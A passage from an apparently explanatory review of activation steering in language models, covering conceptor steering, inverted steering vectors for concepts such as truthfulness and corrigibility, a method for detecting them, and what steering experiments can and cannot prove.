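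### From activations to text

A classifier's score for an edited activation may not match what the model then writes, so the researchers also generated responses to 596 inputs per model. A language model judged whether each steered response expressed the input's own pole more strongly than the unsteered one, and ties did not count as wins. Steering with the conceptor won 47.1% of the time, and keeping only its strongest direction won 50.1%. Adding the difference between the poles won 13.4%, and asking the model to express the pole more strongly won 74.4%.

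These results are good evidence that conceptors can strengthen a value already present in the input. They are little evidence that conceptors can set a new value, because each input was steered only toward the pole it already had. The poor result for adding a vector is also hard to interpret. If the vector had set the sentiment, it should have won often on one pole and rarely on the other, but its rates were similar (16.3% for positive and 12.9% for negative). The steps may therefore have been too small to affect the text much. Conceptors fitted to presence and absence were not tested, so it remains unknown whether fitting them to opposite values works better in generated text.

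### Vectors that detect a concept and suppress it

*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports positive-minus-negative vectors that push in the opposite direction from the one their names suggest, unlike the vectors discussed so far. The experiments used Olmo 3 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B and covered five concepts: refusal, truthfulness, wealth-seeking, myopia (preferring immediate rewards) and corrigibility (accepting correction by humans).

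The researchers computed each vector for one attention head, using questions with two possible answers, one that fits the concept and one that does not. The vector is the head's average output for the fitting answers minus its average for the others. Both answers respond to the same question, so this is close to a value comparison.

An inverted steering vector gives scores that separate answers that fit a concept from answers that don't, but adding it makes the model favour the answers that don't fit. This effect grows fairly steadily with steering strength. For example, one vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUC of 0.97, but the model favoured wealth-seeking answers less with every increase in strength the researchers tested. Broken outputs are an unlikely explanation, because the researchers excluded strengths that produced more invalid answers or made the model choose the same letter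 more than 80% of the time.

Torop and colleagues found inverted vectors for all 15 combinations of model and concept. They steered every head that detected the concept well and kept the three strongest cases for each combination, so this result shows that inverted vectors exist but not how common they are. In a fuller count for Gemma, 85 of 529 candidates across the five concepts were clearly inverted and 95 clearly worked as expected. Among heads with a clear effect, a high AUC therefore barely helped predict the sign of that effect.

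The problem was much smaller when the researchers steered a whole layer's output instead of a single head. Of 91 candidates, 4 were clearly inverted and 13 worked as expected, and all the strongest effects were in the expected direction. This is reassuring because most steering methods, including the conceptors, change the layer's output, but the count covers only one model.

Inversion can occur even when a head detects a concept perfectly. Suppose a concept raises the outputs of two heads, *u* and *v*, by 1 each, and the model's tendency to express the concept is 2*u* − *v*. In ordinary text, the concept raises this tendency by 1. The output *v* rises whenever the concept is present, but adding 1 to *v* alone lowers the tendency by 1. Later layers might use such a head to limit a behaviour, though Torop and colleagues do not establish the mechanism.

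Using the difference of averages helped with the sign errors of concept activation vectors. Torop and colleagues already use this method, so switching to it can't help here.

### Finding the wrong sign without generating text

To find inverted vectors, Torop and colleagues check how steering one head affects later heads that also detect the concept. For each candidate head, they:

1. add its vector at several positive and negative strengths while the model reads questions about the concept
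2. measure how far the output of each later head moves along that head's own vector
3. divide this change by the standard deviation of the head's usual scores, so that different heads are comparable
4. fit a line to the changes, and record its slope
5. average the slopes over all the later heads

A positive average means that steering makes the later heads react as if the concept were present, while a negative average means that they react as if it were absent, which suggests that the vector is inverted. For example, if strengths of −10, 0 and 10 change a later head's score by 0.2, 0 and −0.2 standard deviations, the slope is −0.02.

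On 45 inverted and 45 ordinary vectors, this average distinguished the two kinds with an AUC of 0.91. Its sign alone classified 82% of them correctly. All 90 were clear cases, so the check would probably be less accurate on heads with weaker effects. Its main advantage is speed, because the model doesn't have to generate any text. For corrigibility in Gemma, checking one head took 74 seconds, compared with an estimated hour for generating responses at the same 21 strengths.

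Torop and colleagues then used the check to improve a method called inference-time intervention, which steers the heads that best detect a concept, using the same sign for all of them. They reversed the sign for every head with a negative average, and a language model scored how strongly the new responses expressed each concept. The correction improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, which covered promoting and suppressing five concepts in three models. The improvements ranged from 0.9% to 138%, with the largest for corrigibility in Gemma.

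This is strong evidence that the wrong sign had made the method less effective, because the researchers did not change how they chose the heads or computed the vectors. All three exceptions were in Qwen. When the aim was to make Qwen more truthful, the original method raised its score from 0.83 to 0.91, while the corrected method raised it only to 0.86. Some of the improvements only returned the model to its starting score. For example, when the aim was to make Qwen less truthful, the original method raised the score from 0.83 to 0.85, and the corrected method brought it back to 0.83.

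### Reversing the strength

Subtracting a vector is another easy way to test what it does. For very weak steering, the change in a smooth score is roughly proportional to the strength, so reversing the sign should reverse the change. If the vector sets a value, the reversal should also hold at useful strengths. It did for the positive-minus-negative sentiment vector and for the negation direction that could both insert and remove a "not" in translations.

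Adding and subtracting a presence vector need not have opposite effects. Adding *a + b* to the activation for a text without a door gives the activation for an open door. Subtracting it gives *−a − b*, which corresponds to no text in the example because the door is already absent. Subtraction may therefore do nothing, or disrupt the text in some unrelated way.

Yang and colleagues reversed the direction of weak steering to investigate why it sometimes improved a model's performance on benchmarks unrelated to the steered concept. These benchmarks cover abilities such as mathematics and properties such as social bias. Reversing the direction removed the gains or turned them into losses, so the gains depended on the particular direction and weren't a general benefit of small disturbances. Yang and colleagues suggest that the steered concepts are entangled with the other abilities.

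This result concerns measures other than the concept itself, so it doesn't show that the reversed vectors expressed opposite values. But it does make changes in a model's output harder to attribute to the concept. If a vector for "open door" also affects how agreeable the model is, a steered model might call a door open because the user seems to want that answer. Stronger steering makes this problem worse. In the two Gemma models that Yang and colleagues tested, no activation-editing method expressed the concept more than prompting did without also doing more damage elsewhere.

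### What a steering result can prove

Suppose adding a vector makes a model describe closed doors as open, subtracting it does the reverse, and the amount of text about doors stays the same. This would be strong evidence that later layers use the vector's direction to determine whether the model calls a door open or closed. It would be weaker evidence that the model normally stores the door's position along that direction, because adding the vector may create an activation that no text produces. Replacing the activation for one value with the activation for another avoids much of this problem. Gurnee and colleagues did this with a line's character count, and the model broke the line in a different place.

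Changing how a model describes a door is also easier than changing what it represents as true. A vector might make the word "open" more likely without affecting anything else. A researcher could check this by asking the model whether a cat can walk through the doorway, since the answer depends on whether the door is open but doesn't have to say so. A story with two doors would test binding, meaning whether the vector can change the state of one particular door. If steering makes the model treat both doors as open, the direction controls openness in general, and the model must represent which door is open in some other way. Sentiment experiments can't make these distinctions, because expressing positive sentiment is enough to make a text positive.

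A failed attempt to steer proves less than a successful one. Gangloff's mathematical concept vectors had little effect on what the models wrote, although a truth probe could detect in the same models whether an object met a definition. Inverted vectors can also hide an effect. If a researcher steers ten heads that all detect a value, but five of their vectors are inverted, the effects can cancel out. Steering would then seem not to work, even though all ten heads encode the value and each can influence it.
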